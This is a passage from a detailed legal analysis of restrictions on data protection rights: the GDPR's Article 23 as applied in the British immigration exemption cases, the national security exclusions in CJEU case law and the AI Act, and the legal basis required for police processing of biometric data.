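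The EDPB wants the legislature to define its aim in enough detail to test whether the measure is necessary. "Public security" alone is too vague to judge whether secrecy about a particular file is needed. The legislature should also present evidence of the problem and explain why a milder measure would not solve it. An authority must show someone part of a file if it can do so without harming an investigation, and must supply the rest once the danger has passed. A law that removes all rights against a particular authority fails regardless of necessity, because it does not respect the essence of data protection.

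The EDPB reads "where relevant" narrowly. It says that a restricting law should, as a rule, cover all eight items, and that the legislature must justify any omission. It also wants the risk assessment to appear in the law's preamble, explanatory memorandum or impact assessment, where members of parliament and the public can read it.

In his *Comments on the draft Guidelines 10/2020 of the European Data Protection Board*, submitted to the consultation from Hungary, Zsolt Bártfai argues that the EDPB has no authority to tell parliaments how to write restrictions under Article 23. He points out that the GDPR empowers the board to issue guidelines on applying the regulation, whereas Article 23 is addressed to legislatures making new rules. Only the Court of Justice and national constitutional courts can decide whether a legislature has complied, and they may disagree with the guidelines. The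 GDPR gives the task of advising parliaments to each national data protection authority, not to the EDPB.

Bártfai objected most strongly to a paragraph on regulators' power to go to court over laws that restrict data rights. He thought the EDPB was creating a power that some regulators lacked under national law. The final version dropped that statement, according to the legal publishing site JD Supra. His comment may not have been the reason, since the consultation page for the EDPB's *Guidelines 10/2020 on restrictions under Article 23 GDPR* lists ten responses, most of them from professional bodies, businesses and academics.

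His argument about authority is largely right, since a parliament can ignore the EDPB's guidelines without breaking the law. But several of the requirements he criticised restate what the Court of Justice had already held, and a court can adopt the EDPB's reading. British judges did so twice in the immigration cases.

### What national laws contained in December 2019

The most systematic comparison of these laws is the *Report on the implementation of specific provisions of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, which the firm TIPIK Legal wrote for the European Commission. The Commission published it on 6 January 2021, according to JD Supra. TIPIK examined national laws in force on 19 December 2019 in every member state except Slovenia, which had not yet notified any law to the Commission. It excluded the UK, which had since left the EU.

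The researchers looked for restrictions under Article 23 in five areas: public security, public administration, public health, taxation and migration. They noted which rights each law restricted and whether the legislature had tested necessity and proportionality or left this to the organisation holding the data. They then compared each law with the eight items in Article 23(2).

The table below counts the states from the report's country lists. It includes general clauses, such as the German and Polish references to public tasks, where the report treats them as covering the area. It excludes Cyprus, whose law referred to the aims in Article 23(1) without detail.

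| Area | States that restricted rights | Of these, states with no provision on any of the eight items | Most complete law described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public security | 19 | 7 | Malta and the Netherlands: all eight, without further detail |
| Public administration | 13 | 11 | Netherlands: three items, others only for some registers |
| Public health | 9 | 5 | Greece: one item; no details for Belgium or the Netherlands |
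| Taxation | 15 | 7 | Sweden: all but the right to be informed |
| Migration | 9 | 5 | Sweden: all but the right to be informed |

No state had implemented all the safeguards for public administration, health, taxation or migration. For public security, Malta and the Netherlands reproduced the whole list, but "without any further specification". People learn no more from a law that requires safeguards against abuse without describing any than they do from the GDPR itself, so the count overstates how specific these two laws were.

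Belgium's law on public security covered only four items, but it was more informative because people could work out from it which files were secret and who could lift the secrecy. It prevented people from learning about data that came directly or indirectly from bodies such as the intelligence services, the police and the courts. The organisation holding such data could not disclose it unless a law required disclosure in litigation or the originating authority agreed. The organisation also had to limit staff access and protect the data against loss or alteration.

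Greece restricted the right to information where informing people would endanger an authority's task or public security. For public security, its law addressed only one item in Article 23(2), the right to be informed of the restriction. German public bodies could similarly withhold information if providing it would jeopardise the proper performance of their tasks. The European Commission report found none of the Article 23(2) safeguards in the German law on public health.

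Sweden came closest to what Article 23 describes. Its laws on tax, customs and debt enforcement removed the right to object to lawful processing so that the agencies could work efficiently. Separate statutes specified purposes, types of data, the agencies responsible and storage periods. Customs staff, for example, could search their records only by name, national identification number and information about registered documents, and could not use criminal convictions as search terms. But the restriction applied automatically, without anyone considering the individual's reasons for objecting.

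Estonia's migration law allowed authorities to withhold more. If disclosure could endanger the security of Estonia or an allied country, they could refuse to tell a person what type of data they had collected, where it came from, on what legal basis and why. The law named the body responsible and set retention periods but covered none of the other items listed in Article 23(2).

States also differed on who had to test whether a restriction was necessary. For public security, according to the European Commission report, seven states had done the test in the law itself, six left it to the organisation holding the data, and the data protection acts of five others did not require one. When the test is left to the organisation, the body that wants to refuse a request also decides whether the refusal is necessary. For taxation, most states with a test left it to the organisation.

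The findings do not show how many laws are illegal. Article 23(2) requires each listed item only "where relevant", and the researchers did not decide which items were relevant to each law. They also examined selected examples, so the findings omit any safeguards in statutes they did not read. Several states have amended their laws since 2019. Even so, the number of laws that contain none of the listed items is hard to explain by relevance alone, because it is hard to imagine a restriction whose purpose and scope are both irrelevant.

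### The British immigration exemption, 2018 to 2021

British courts have tested one restriction against Article 23's list item by item. The Data Protection Act 2018 introduced an immigration exemption with no equivalent in the previous British law. Most data rights did not apply to the extent that applying them "would be likely to prejudice" effective immigration control, or the investigation of activities that would undermine it. People could lose their rights to be informed, to see their data, to have it erased and to object to its use, but they kept the right to have errors corrected. Any organisation, including a private landlord, could use the exemption. An organisation that passed data to the Home Office, the interior ministry, could refuse requests to the same extent as the Home Office.

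The government had practical reasons for wanting the exemption. The High Court noted that the Home Office prefers to handle immigration by civil means, so the GDPR usually applies instead of the looser rules on police data. Someone might abscond after learning from a data request that officers are about to detain them, or could adjust their evidence after reading a caseworker's notes. Neither the claimants nor the regulator denied that some exemption could be justified.

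In the exemption's first year, the Home Office relied on it in 10,823 cases, 59% of its responses to requests for access to immigration data, according to the Court of Appeal's *The Open Rights Group v SSHD* (2021; SSHD is the Home Secretary). An internal check of 100 decisions found that staff mostly removed small amounts of information, usually about a watch list. But the records were not always reliable. A 2016 review for the immigration inspectorate checked searches that had marked people as disqualified from having a bank account and found that one in ten was wrong. People who cannot see their file have little chance of discovering such a mistake.

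The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, and the3million, an organisation of EU citizens in the UK, challenged the exemption in August 2018. They lost in the High Court in October 2019. The judge found the wording clear and held that the safeguards could be elsewhere in the law, including in official guidance.

On appeal, the government argued that Article 23(2) is a list of topics already covered by the GDPR's general rules, the Human Rights Act and the regulator's powers, and that individual decisions would be lawful if officials applied those rules correctly. The Court of Appeal rejected this on 26 May 2021. Lord Justice Warby reasoned that paragraph 2 would have no significant purpose if general law were enough. He held that it requires a legislative measure that is tailored to the restriction, legally enforceable, precise and foreseeable in its effects. A general duty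 to act proportionately does not protect people unless the legislature has considered how the restriction will affect them. He added that the EDPB's draft guidelines supported this conclusion.

The court said the exemption contained "nothing, specific or otherwise" about any of the eight items. This was slightly overstated, because the text did name a purpose and list the rights it restricted, and judges accepted those passages two years later. The court left open what form the missing provisions should take. It also accepted that a legislature might properly consider an item and find it irrelevant, but the British government had not claimed to have done so.

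The court then gave the government until 31 January 2022 to change the law and kept the exemption in force for both public and private bodies in the meantime. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Court of Appeal suspends declaration that the immigration exemption*, the judges accepted that employers had heavy legal duties on immigration and that a sudden change would disrupt employers.

### The second version and its failure

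New regulations, which took effect on the last day allowed, let only the Home Secretary use the exemption. Officials had to decide case by case, record their reasons and tell the person concerned, unless telling them would harm immigration control. The Home Secretary also had to publish a policy document explaining how officials applied the exemption and prevented abuse, and officials had to "have regard" to it. The data protection regulator and the campaigners had warned that the draft was inadequate.

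On 29 March 2023 the High Court found that two of the disputed items were missing from the regulations. The first was safeguards against abuse. The regulations required a policy document but did not prescribe the safeguards it should contain. Parliament did not vote on the document, and the Home Secretary could rewrite it at any time. Officials who had considered the policy could still act against it, and a person could not sue them under data protection law for doing so.

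The government compared this document with the "appropriate policy document" that British law requires for many uses of sensitive data under Article 9(2)(g). Mr Justice Saini rejected the analogy. Article 9 requires "suitable and specific measures", and Parliament had already specified the permitted purposes in the Act, but Article 23 requires the regulations themselves to contain specific provisions on safeguards. A policy document can therefore satisfy Article 9 without satisfying Article 23.

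The second missing item was the risks to people's rights. The explanatory memorandum stated that nothing more was needed on this point, as did the version of an unpublished note written before the regulations. That note contained the government's only risk assessment. The judge found that the government had failed to appreciate the vulnerability of many of the people concerned, who often lacked money, advice and time. He suggested that the law could direct officials to consider a person's vulnerability and their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights and the Refugee Convention.

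He also found that the regulations did not require officials to weigh the harm to immigration control against the harm to the person, a defect that is not on the list. The policy document did require this, but the exemption could not be lawful without the duty, so the duty belonged in the law.

The campaigners lost on other points. The judge rejected their argument that "effective immigration control" was too vague a purpose, because other statutes use the phrase without difficulty and a narrower one would not fit the range of situations. He also saw no need for a separate storage period, because the exemption lasts only while disclosure would cause harm and Article 23 never allows anyone to keep data longer than necessary. A broad purpose can therefore be lawful if other parts of the law limit how officials may rely on it.

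This time the government appealed, and it lost on 11 December 2023. In *The3Million v SSHD* (2023), the Court of Appeal confirmed that both items were missing but did not decide whether the balancing test had to be explicit. Lord Justice Singh said safeguards had to be in the legislation for a constitutional reason. If ministers could obtain a power from Parliament and put its limits in a policy, they could later remove those limits without asking Parliament again. The Spanish Constitutional Court had likewise held in 2019 that a regulator's circular could not supply safeguards missing from a statute.

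The Home Office argued that it needed flexibility to respond to changing circumstances. The judge replied that the regulations could provide that flexibility, and quoted a 2022 ruling in which the Court of Justice allowed laws to use terms open enough to adapt to different situations. A legislature can therefore meet the requirement to be specific without listing every case in advance.

| Item in Article 23(2) | 2018 text, as judged in May 2021 | 2022 regulations, as judged in 2023 |
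|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Missing | Sufficient |
| Categories of data | Missing | Not in dispute |
| Scope | Missing | Sufficient |
| Safeguards against abuse | Missing | Missing |
| Who may use the restriction | Missing | Sufficient: only the Home Secretary |
| Storage periods | Missing | No further provision needed |
| Risks to people's rights | Missing | Missing |
| Right to be informed | Missing | Not in dispute |
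| Time from first ruling against it to replacement | 8 months | 11 months |

Officials estimated that a third version of the exemption would take around six months. The Court of Appeal allowed three months because it had already found the exemption unlawful twice. New regulations in March 2024 wrote into Schedule 2 itself the duty to balance the person's interests against the risk to immigration control, and to consider vulnerability and human rights.

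The Home Office never had to stop using the exemption between 2018 and 2024, because the courts suspended or stayed the effect of each ruling against it. In the first five months of the 2022 version, it relied on the exemption in 66% of its responses to access requests, a higher share than before the first ruling. People who asked for their files in those years still received them with passages removed under an unlawful rule.

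The British judgments do not bind courts in the EU, but they apply almost the same text, and the 2021 ruling relies mainly on Court of Justice case law from before the end of the Brexit transition period. The German and Greek clauses that let a public body withhold information when disclosure would endanger its tasks resemble the British exemption of 2018, and a court that followed Lord Justice Warby's reasoning would probably ask the same questions about them.

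## How far does "national security" take an activity outside EU law?

National security takes an activity outside the GDPR only when a state authority carries it out to protect the state. Since 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that a telecoms company that stores customer data on a government's orders remains under EU law, even if the government wants the data to catch spies. The AI Act's exclusion is wider because it also covers private companies.

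British campaigners could ask judges to test the immigration exemption against the eight items in Article 23(2) only because data protection law applied to the Home Office's files.

### What the treaty leaves to member states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect the essential functions of its member states, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. It adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaty contains no such provision for law and order, on which the EU legislates. A government that wants to avoid EU law therefore has a reason to describe a police matter as national security.

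Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR exempts data processing "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law". The article does not mention national security, but recital 16 gives it as an example. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of phone and internet communications, explicitly excludes activities concerning public security, defence and state security in Article 1(3). Neither law defines national security or settles what happens when a state requires a private company to carry out such activities.

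### Why a phone company's duties stay under EU law

The Court of Justice dealt with both points in two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms operators to hand over communications data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), the French and Belgian cases in which the Court also applied Article 23, operators had to store such data about all their customers. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of messages.

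*How Europe's Intelligence Services Aim to Avoid the EU's Highest Court* (Christakis and Propp, 2021) reports that nine governments intervened. They argued that, under Article 4(2) of the treaty and Article 1(3) of the directive, the CJEU could not review national laws that require operators to keep data or pass it to an authority. The CJEU ruled that the directive does apply to these laws.

The Court began with Article 15(1) of the directive, which allows states to restrict the confidentiality of communications by law to safeguard national security. No state would need that permission if every national security measure were already outside the directive. The Court then read the exclusion in Article 1(3) as covering only the state's own activities. An operator that stores or transmits customer records on a state's orders is still processing data as part of its business, which the directive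 regulates.

The Court found the same division in the GDPR. Article 2(2)(d) excludes police work only where "competent authorities" process the data, and Article 23 lets national law restrict GDPR rights to protect national security, which presupposes that the GDPR applies. In 2006 the Court had placed airlines' transfers of passenger data to the United States outside the 1995 data protection directive. It now explained that that directive had excluded processing for state security regardless of who did it, whereas the newer laws distinguish by who does it.

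If an intelligence service taps a cable itself, without imposing a duty on the operator, the directive does not apply. The service then has to comply only with national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

*National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2024) welcomes the result but finds the reasoning circular and inconsistent. In 2009 the Court treated the storage of communications data as a commercial activity, separate from any later use by the police. In 2016 it brought police access under the directive too, reasoning that companies store the data only so that authorities can see it. The criticism is fair, but the directive is difficult to interpret because it mentions state security both in the clause that excludes activities and in the clause that permits restrictions, and each clause has to have some effect. Choosing between the clauses according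 to who handles the data gives both an effect, although the wording does not require this reading.

### What counts as national security

In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court defined national security as a country's main interest in protecting the state's essential functions and its society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state, such as terrorism.

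The definition of national security overlaps with that of public security. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou point to a 2010 ruling in which the Court said that threats to essential public services, the survival of the population, foreign relations or military interests could affect public security. Terrorism falls under both definitions, as would an attack on a power station.

The Court therefore relied on the seriousness and specificity of the threat, which must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, and differ from the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances or serious crime. A government can justify an emergency measure with evidence about a particular group or plot, but this test is harder to apply to a computer system that an agency buys for ten years. Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog that nobody putting an AI system on the market can judge when a foreseeable threat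 will become a general one.

Courts can reject a government's claim that a matter concerns national security. The European Court of Human Rights has no general definition of the term, but in 2008 it refused to let Bulgaria stretch it "beyond its natural meaning" to justify expelling a man over alleged drug trafficking. In 2022 the Court of Justice refused to let Belgium use airline passenger data for general monitoring by its intelligence services, because the EU directive on such data allows its use only against terrorism and serious crime.

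### National security ranks above serious crime

After ruling that EU law applied to the data retention laws, the Court had to decide what governments could order. It rejected the British system of bulk transfers, which it found went beyond what was strictly necessary, even for national security. It was more lenient about storage and ranked the possible aims of storage by importance.

| Aim | What a government may order operators to keep |
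|---|---|
| National security, during a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Traffic and location data of all users, for a limited but renewable period, subject to review by a court or independent body |
| Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Traffic and location data of selected people or places; IP addresses, which identify internet connections, of all users for a limited period |
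| Crime in general | Records of users' civil identity |

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou observe that when the Court applied EU law to national security measures, it added protection but also gave mass storage of communications data for national security a lawful basis in EU law, which it had denied to the police.

France was not satisfied with the concession. According to Christakis and Propp, the French government asked the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to disregard the judgment. The government argued that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by taking over a sovereign responsibility that member states had never transferred to the EU.

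On 21 April 2021, the Council of State declined to review whether the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers, but said that the French constitution remained supreme. French judges would set aside EU law, as the Court of Justice interpreted it, if it left constitutional requirements such as preventing terrorism without effective protection. The judges did not find this necessary. The Council of State held that the threat to France justified general data storage for national security, provided that the government regularly reviewed the threat. It declared general storage of traffic and location data for ordinary criminal investigations unlawful and gave the government six months to change the rules.

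The Council of State also let the police use the data that operators were storing for national security. Under EU law, investigators can order an operator to preserve existing data quickly before it disappears, and the Council of State allowed them to use such orders to reach the stored data. In practice, detectives investigating a serious crime could still consult a year of records about everyone. Belgium's Constitutional Court, whose questions the Court of Justice had answered in the same judgment, annulled the Belgian law the day after the Council of State's ruling.

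The Court of Justice ruled out the French solution in April 2022, in an Irish case (C-140/20) brought by a man convicted of murder partly on the basis of phone data. The European Commission suggested that particularly serious crime might count as a threat to national security, but the Court rejected this. Denmark argued that the police should at least have access to data already stored for national security. The Court rejected this too, because allowing access for a less important aim would make the ranking of aims meaningless. In September 2022 it applied the same ranking to a German law that required storage for only four or ten weeks.

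### The GDPR exclusion after the Latvian and Austrian cases

The data retention rulings decided when private companies are outside EU law. The CJEU's *Latvijas Republikas Saeima (Penalty Points)* (2021) addressed the same issue for public authorities. The Court first had to decide whether the GDPR applied to Latvia's disclosure of drivers' penalty points. It found that Article 2(2)(a) excludes only what state authorities do to safeguard national security, or activities in the same category, and that road safety is not in that category. In 2022, in a Bulgarian case about filming vote counts, the Court found that the organisation of elections is not in it either.

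The hardest case was the CJEU's *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (C-33/22, 2024). The Austrian parliament had set up a committee to investigate whether politicians had influenced the BVT, an agency responsible for protecting the constitution and fighting terrorism. In September 2018, an undercover police officer who investigated street crime testified before the committee. He asked it to keep his name secret, but parliament published the minutes on its website with his full name. When he complained, the data protection authority said that it could not supervise parliament.

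The Court held that the exclusion depends on the nature of the activity, not on whether the body is public or private or which branch of the state it belongs to. It disagreed with the president of the lower house of parliament and the Czech government, who argued that scrutiny of the BVT's work concerned national security because the work itself did. Scrutinising an agency for political influence did not appear to be an activity intended to safeguard national security, although the Austrian court still had to verify this.

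The judgment contains a general rule, not limited to parliaments, that an authority whose main task is national security is still subject to the GDPR when it processes data for its other activities. An intelligence service's payroll is a likely example. The Court also repeated that a government's aim of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" by itself, a principle it had applied in 2021 to the working hours of Slovenian soldiers.

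The Court pointed to Article 23, under which Austria could pass a law restricting GDPR rights if parliament needed to withhold or disclose information for reasons of national security. Nothing in the case file showed that Austria had such a law, or that anyone had thought it necessary to publish the witness's name. The ruling thus narrows the exclusion and moves the disputed cases to Article 23, where a court can check necessity and proportionality.

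### How the exclusion got into the AI Act

Governments that disliked the 2020 rulings tried to change the legislation the Court had interpreted. The EU had been negotiating a replacement for the ePrivacy Directive since 2017. Christakis and Propp report that in January 2021 France told the other states it would not vote for the new regulation without a broad exclusion for national security. The Council, which represents the governments, adopted the French proposal in February 2021. Its text excluded measures concerning national security and defence "regardless of who is carrying out those activities", including private operators working at an authority's request. The European Parliament's lead negotiator rejected the change. The regulation never passed, and in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal.

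By then the idea had also entered the negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" (ECNL, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, 2022). ECNL, a European organisation that supports civil society groups, campaigned against a wider exclusion. In late 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, circulated a compromise text that added national security to the exclusion. The Council's formal position of December 2022 dropped the word "exclusively" and added the phrase about the type of entity from the ePrivacy negotiations. Parliament's position of June 2023 limited the exclusion to military purposes.

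The final text combines the drafts. According to Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, it includes national security because several governments, led by France, refused to drop it. The word "exclusively" returned from the Commission's draft and now limits a much broader exclusion than the one the Commission proposed.

### The wording of Article 2(3) and recital 24

*Article 2*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, reproduces two of the three parts of Article 2(3). Under the opening subparagraph, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity entrusted by the Member States" with related tasks. This covers a private contractor only if a member state has given it the task.

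The next subparagraph excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them, with or without modification, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whatever type of entity carries out the activities, and the text does not require a state to have entrusted the entity with them. On a literal reading, a company that on its own initiative scans its visitors' faces for foreign agents could claim the exclusion. A court would probably reject the claim, since the treaty makes national security the responsibility of the state.

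The last subparagraph exempts systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for the same purposes. An agency can therefore buy the results of an analysis run outside the EU without bringing the foreign company under the Act.

"Exclusively" suggests that a single other purpose would bring a system under the Act, while "in so far" suggests treating its uses separately. Recital 24 reconciles the two mostly by treating the uses separately. The Act covers a system that a company sells for both national security and police work, but not an intelligence service's use of it, even if the service bought an ordinary commercial product. "Exclusively" therefore restricts sellers much more than agencies.

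The recital's opening words, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, omit "exclusively" and resemble the Council's 2022 text. A recital helps judges interpret an article but cannot override it, so the stricter "exclusively" in Article 2(3) should prevail if the two conflict.

### A tool that an intelligence service lends to the police

Suppose a national intelligence service buys software that searches recorded video for a face. The vendor developed it for intelligence services and sells it only to them. The service uses it to follow a suspected foreign agent, and a year later lends it for a week to detectives looking for an armed robber.

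The sale and the hunt for the agent are outside the AI Act, so the vendor does not need to write the technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems or test the software for accuracy across ethnic groups. The service's own searches are also outside the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. But if a law obliges railway companies to hand over their recordings to the service, that duty falls within EU law under the 2020 rulings, and that law must be necessary and proportionate.

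The detectives' search is law enforcement, so the Act applies from the moment they use the software, even if they use it for only a week. Under recital 24, the body that uses a system for a new purpose must make sure the system complies. Article 25 may also give the police the duties of a provider, because they have turned a system that the Act did not cover into a high-risk one. They would then need documentation that the vendor never produced. The high-risk requirements do not start until December 2027, or possibly August 2030 if a tool that the intelligence service acquired earlier counts as an older system, but national police data law applies immediately.

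If the service kept the software and ran the search for the detectives instead, it would make little difference, because the AI Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police. Under the Austrian judgment, the service's main task does not exempt its other work from data protection law.

The difficult case arises when the service is following the suspected agent, its software happens to recognise the robber, and an officer passes the name to the police. The service used the system exclusively for national security, and the police never used it. The Act has no rule on intelligence services passing such results to the police. Whether the police may store and use the name depends on national law on intelligence services and police data. A police force that often receives such tips could benefit from face recognition without meeting the Act's conditions, and few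 outsiders would be able to notice.

### Does the AI Act contradict the Court?

Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that the Court's 2020 judgments limit the national security exception to purely governmental activity, and that Article 2(3) of the AI Act ignores this limit by covering private companies. She adds that this case law ranks above the Act because it interprets the treaties. She expects that a future ruling could bring the Act's scope back into line with it.

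The governments rely on the same treaty, arguing that they never gave the EU power over national security. They argue that no intelligence service can now work without private companies that run networks and write software, so the reservation in Article 4(2) would protect very little if involving a company were enough to bring a measure under EU law. A Lawfare article on data retention describes how EU principles meant for the private sector have indirectly set the standards for security services. The governments can also point out that their agencies remain bound by the Convention.

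Christakis and Propp explained in 2021 that governments minded the Convention less because Strasbourg judgments on surveillance often take years and the judges there usually allow states more discretion on national security than the Court of Justice does. Challenges to a 2015 French intelligence law were still pending six years later.

Both sides claim too much. The 2020 judgments interpreted the scope of the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR, which are worded differently from the AI Act. The EU does not have to regulate everything it has the power to regulate, and it could have left vendors of intelligence software out of the AI Act as a matter of policy, so Article 2(3) does not automatically conflict with the case law. But governments cannot say that the treaty required the EU to exclude these vendors, since the Court has held that duties on private companies can come under EU law even when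 they serve national security. Recital 24 relies on Article 4(2) to justify the whole exclusion, and that justification is weakest for private companies.

The exclusion also takes activities outside the AI Act only, not the rest of EU law. When the Council proposed a similar clause for the ePrivacy Regulation, Christakis and Propp expected it would probably put the activities it covered outside EU law. The EDPB said in March 2021 that the GDPR would still apply. The EDPB's view fits the judgments better, because the GDPR has its own exclusion, which the Council's clause would not have changed. Vogiatzoglou makes the same point about the AI Act. A company that processes personal data for an intelligence service under a legal duty must comply with the GDPR even though its AI system is exempt from the Act.

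She doubts that many companies will develop AI for national security alone, since a vendor with a wider market has to comply anyway. She also thinks that vendors serving both markets will have to build two versions, although nothing in the Act prevents them from selling the compliant one to both. If she is right about the market, many intelligence services will use software that meets the Act's technical requirements. But those services would not be bound by the Act's bans and duties for users, including the ban on live face recognition in public.

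The Court of Justice could limit the exclusion without declaring it invalid. "National security" is a term in an EU regulation, so the Court can decide whether it covers border checks or the policing of a protest. Vogiatzoglou mentions that campaigners fear abuse in border management. But someone would first have to bring a case, and until then each government applies its own understanding of the term.

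### Whether it should matter who handles the data

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou object to the Court's whole method of deciding whether EU law applies by looking at who processes the data. They consider it unworkable when agencies and companies share the work, and use two products to show the problem.

Police in the German state of Hesse used data analysis software from the American company Palantir to connect people, places and events across several police databases and telecoms records. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the police laws allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. Hesse's use of the software came under the Law Enforcement Directive because it was police work. But if an intelligence service ran the same software for national security, it would be unclear whether EU law applied. On a narrow reading of the 2020 judgments it would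 not, because Palantir would be supplying a tool and not storing customers' data under a legal duty. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou also report a broader reading by Douwe Korff, a data protection lawyer, under which EU law would apply because intelligence services exchange data with police forces and other bodies subject to it.

The other product is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, which some EU governments have admitted buying. It can read encrypted messages, copy photos and turn on a phone's microphone and camera, and it can infect the phone without the owner clicking on anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, said that it threatens the essence of the right to privacy. An intelligence service can use Pegasus without help from a phone company, so Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou conclude that its use for national security would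 be outside EU law. A rule that makes operators store call records is inside EU law, which gives people stronger protection against the less intrusive measure.

They propose to look instead at the people affected, so that EU fundamental rights would apply to national security measures whoever carries them out. This would remove the anomaly, but it would also remove most of the boundary, since nearly every measure of an intelligence service affects someone's data. Judges could hardly adopt the proposal by interpretation alone, because the Charter applies only within the scope of EU law. The anomaly is real, and the AI Act does nothing to reduce it, since it excludes both the agency and its supplier.

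### The Council of Europe convention and the South Korean law

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, words the exclusion differently. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, so each state can choose, whereas the AI Act excludes these activities for everyone. The treaty allows this choice on the understanding that the activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and democratic institutions. This condition adds few new duties for EU members, which are already bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, but it restates their existing ones, which Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not. The treaty excludes national defence without any such condition.

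South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. A commercial product that an agency buys would not literally qualify, because it was not developed only for those purposes. In the EU, the agency's use would be enough for the exclusion to apply.

The Korean exclusion also depends on a public decree in which the government has to state which systems are excluded. The president's administration writes the decree, so it is a weak limit on the executive. But a Korean court or journalist can at least compare an agency's system with the published description, whereas the EU exclusion applies without any government having to invoke it publicly.

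## What must a law contain before police may process biometric data?

A law that lets police process biometric data must define specific purposes, require officers to assess each case and limit how long they keep the data. Since 2023 the Court of Justice has developed these requirements from the Law Enforcement Directive, which applies to police work not excluded from EU law on national security grounds. Article 10 of the directive, a single sentence, requires strict necessity, safeguards and, in most cases, a basis in law. Many member states copied that sentence into national law, so their police must apply its test without a law that describes when they may use face recognition.

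### Article 10 and strict necessity

Article 10 of the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/680*, 2016) protects the same special categories of data as the GDPR. Police may process them "only where strictly necessary", with appropriate safeguards, and only if EU or national law authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public.

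Article 10 sets a stricter test of necessity than the directive applies to ordinary data, where processing need only be "necessary". It does not also require a substantial public interest, because everything police do under the directive already serves to fight crime or protect public security.

A photograph becomes biometric data only through technical processing that makes it possible to identify someone. Face recognition software converts a face into a template, a digital representation of its features, compares it with stored templates, and reports a match when the estimated probability passes a threshold set by the user or developer. A law that lets police install cameras therefore does not by itself let them recognise the people in the recordings. The ground for processing data that people have published also gives police little help. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial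 recognition technology* (2022) explain that posting a photo online does not publish the template that software can extract from it.

Article 8 of the directive also requires national law to specify at least the objectives of the processing, the data to be processed and the purposes. Article 5 requires states to set time limits for erasing data or for reviewing whether police still need it. Under Article 6, police must distinguish as far as possible between suspects, convicted people, victims and others such as witnesses.

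### Copying the article into national law

To transpose the directive, each state must write the strict necessity test into its own law. To use the first ground, it also needs a second provision that authorises the processing. If a state only copies Article 10, its law permits face recognition where the law authorises it, but no provision gives that authorisation.

In December 2024, many states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had no specific legal basis for police to process biometric data, according to Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024). They conclude that without one, police there could not lawfully process the data that live face recognition needs.

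The EDPB had raised the objection two years earlier, arguing that the law must give people an adequate indication of when police may collect their data, and that a mere transposition of Article 10 "would lack precision and foreseeability". It wants parliaments to consult the data protection authority before they legislate, and to aim the measure at particular people for a particular reason, such as fighting specific serious crimes. It considers processing strictly necessary only if it is indispensable, which rules out anything general or systematic. If nothing suggests even a remote link between a person and a crime, the EDPB thinks police most likely have no justification for processing that person's data.

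Taken literally, that last point would rule out most live face recognition in public, because the software has to scan everyone to find one suspect. The EDPB accepts this consequence. It had already called for a ban on some uses, including remote biometric identification in public places, and it repeated that call when it adopted the final guidelines (EDPB, 2023).

The guidelines do not bind parliaments, but in January 2023 the Court of Justice likewise held that national provisions transposing Article 10 must be distinguished from those that authorise police to process the data.

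### Routine collection from everyone accused

The Court made this distinction in Case C-205/21. In March 2021 the Bulgarian authorities accused a woman, V.S., of belonging to a criminal group formed to commit tax fraud. Police asked for her fingerprints, a photograph and a DNA sample, and she refused. Bulgarian law required police to collect all three from anyone accused of an intentional offence that public prosecutors pursue, which covers most offences in the criminal code. If the person refused, a judge had to authorise the police to use compulsion, after seeing only copies of the accusation and the refusal.

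Bulgaria copied Article 10 of the directive into its data protection act and authorised the collection in its law on the interior ministry. The second law also referred to Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not apply to police work. In *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice held that such a reference is acceptable if the national provisions, read together, make it clear that the directive applies.

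But the Court rejected the routine collection. Because EU lawmakers had added the words on strict necessity to the Commission's proposal, it concluded that they wanted a more rigorous assessment. Evidence strong enough to accuse someone does not show that police need that person's DNA, because the sample may add nothing to a case they can already make. Whether they need it for other investigations depends on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence, any links to other proceedings and the person's criminal record. Police must also check whether less sensitive data, such as civil status records, would be enough. The law must define its purposes precisely enough to make this assessment possible.

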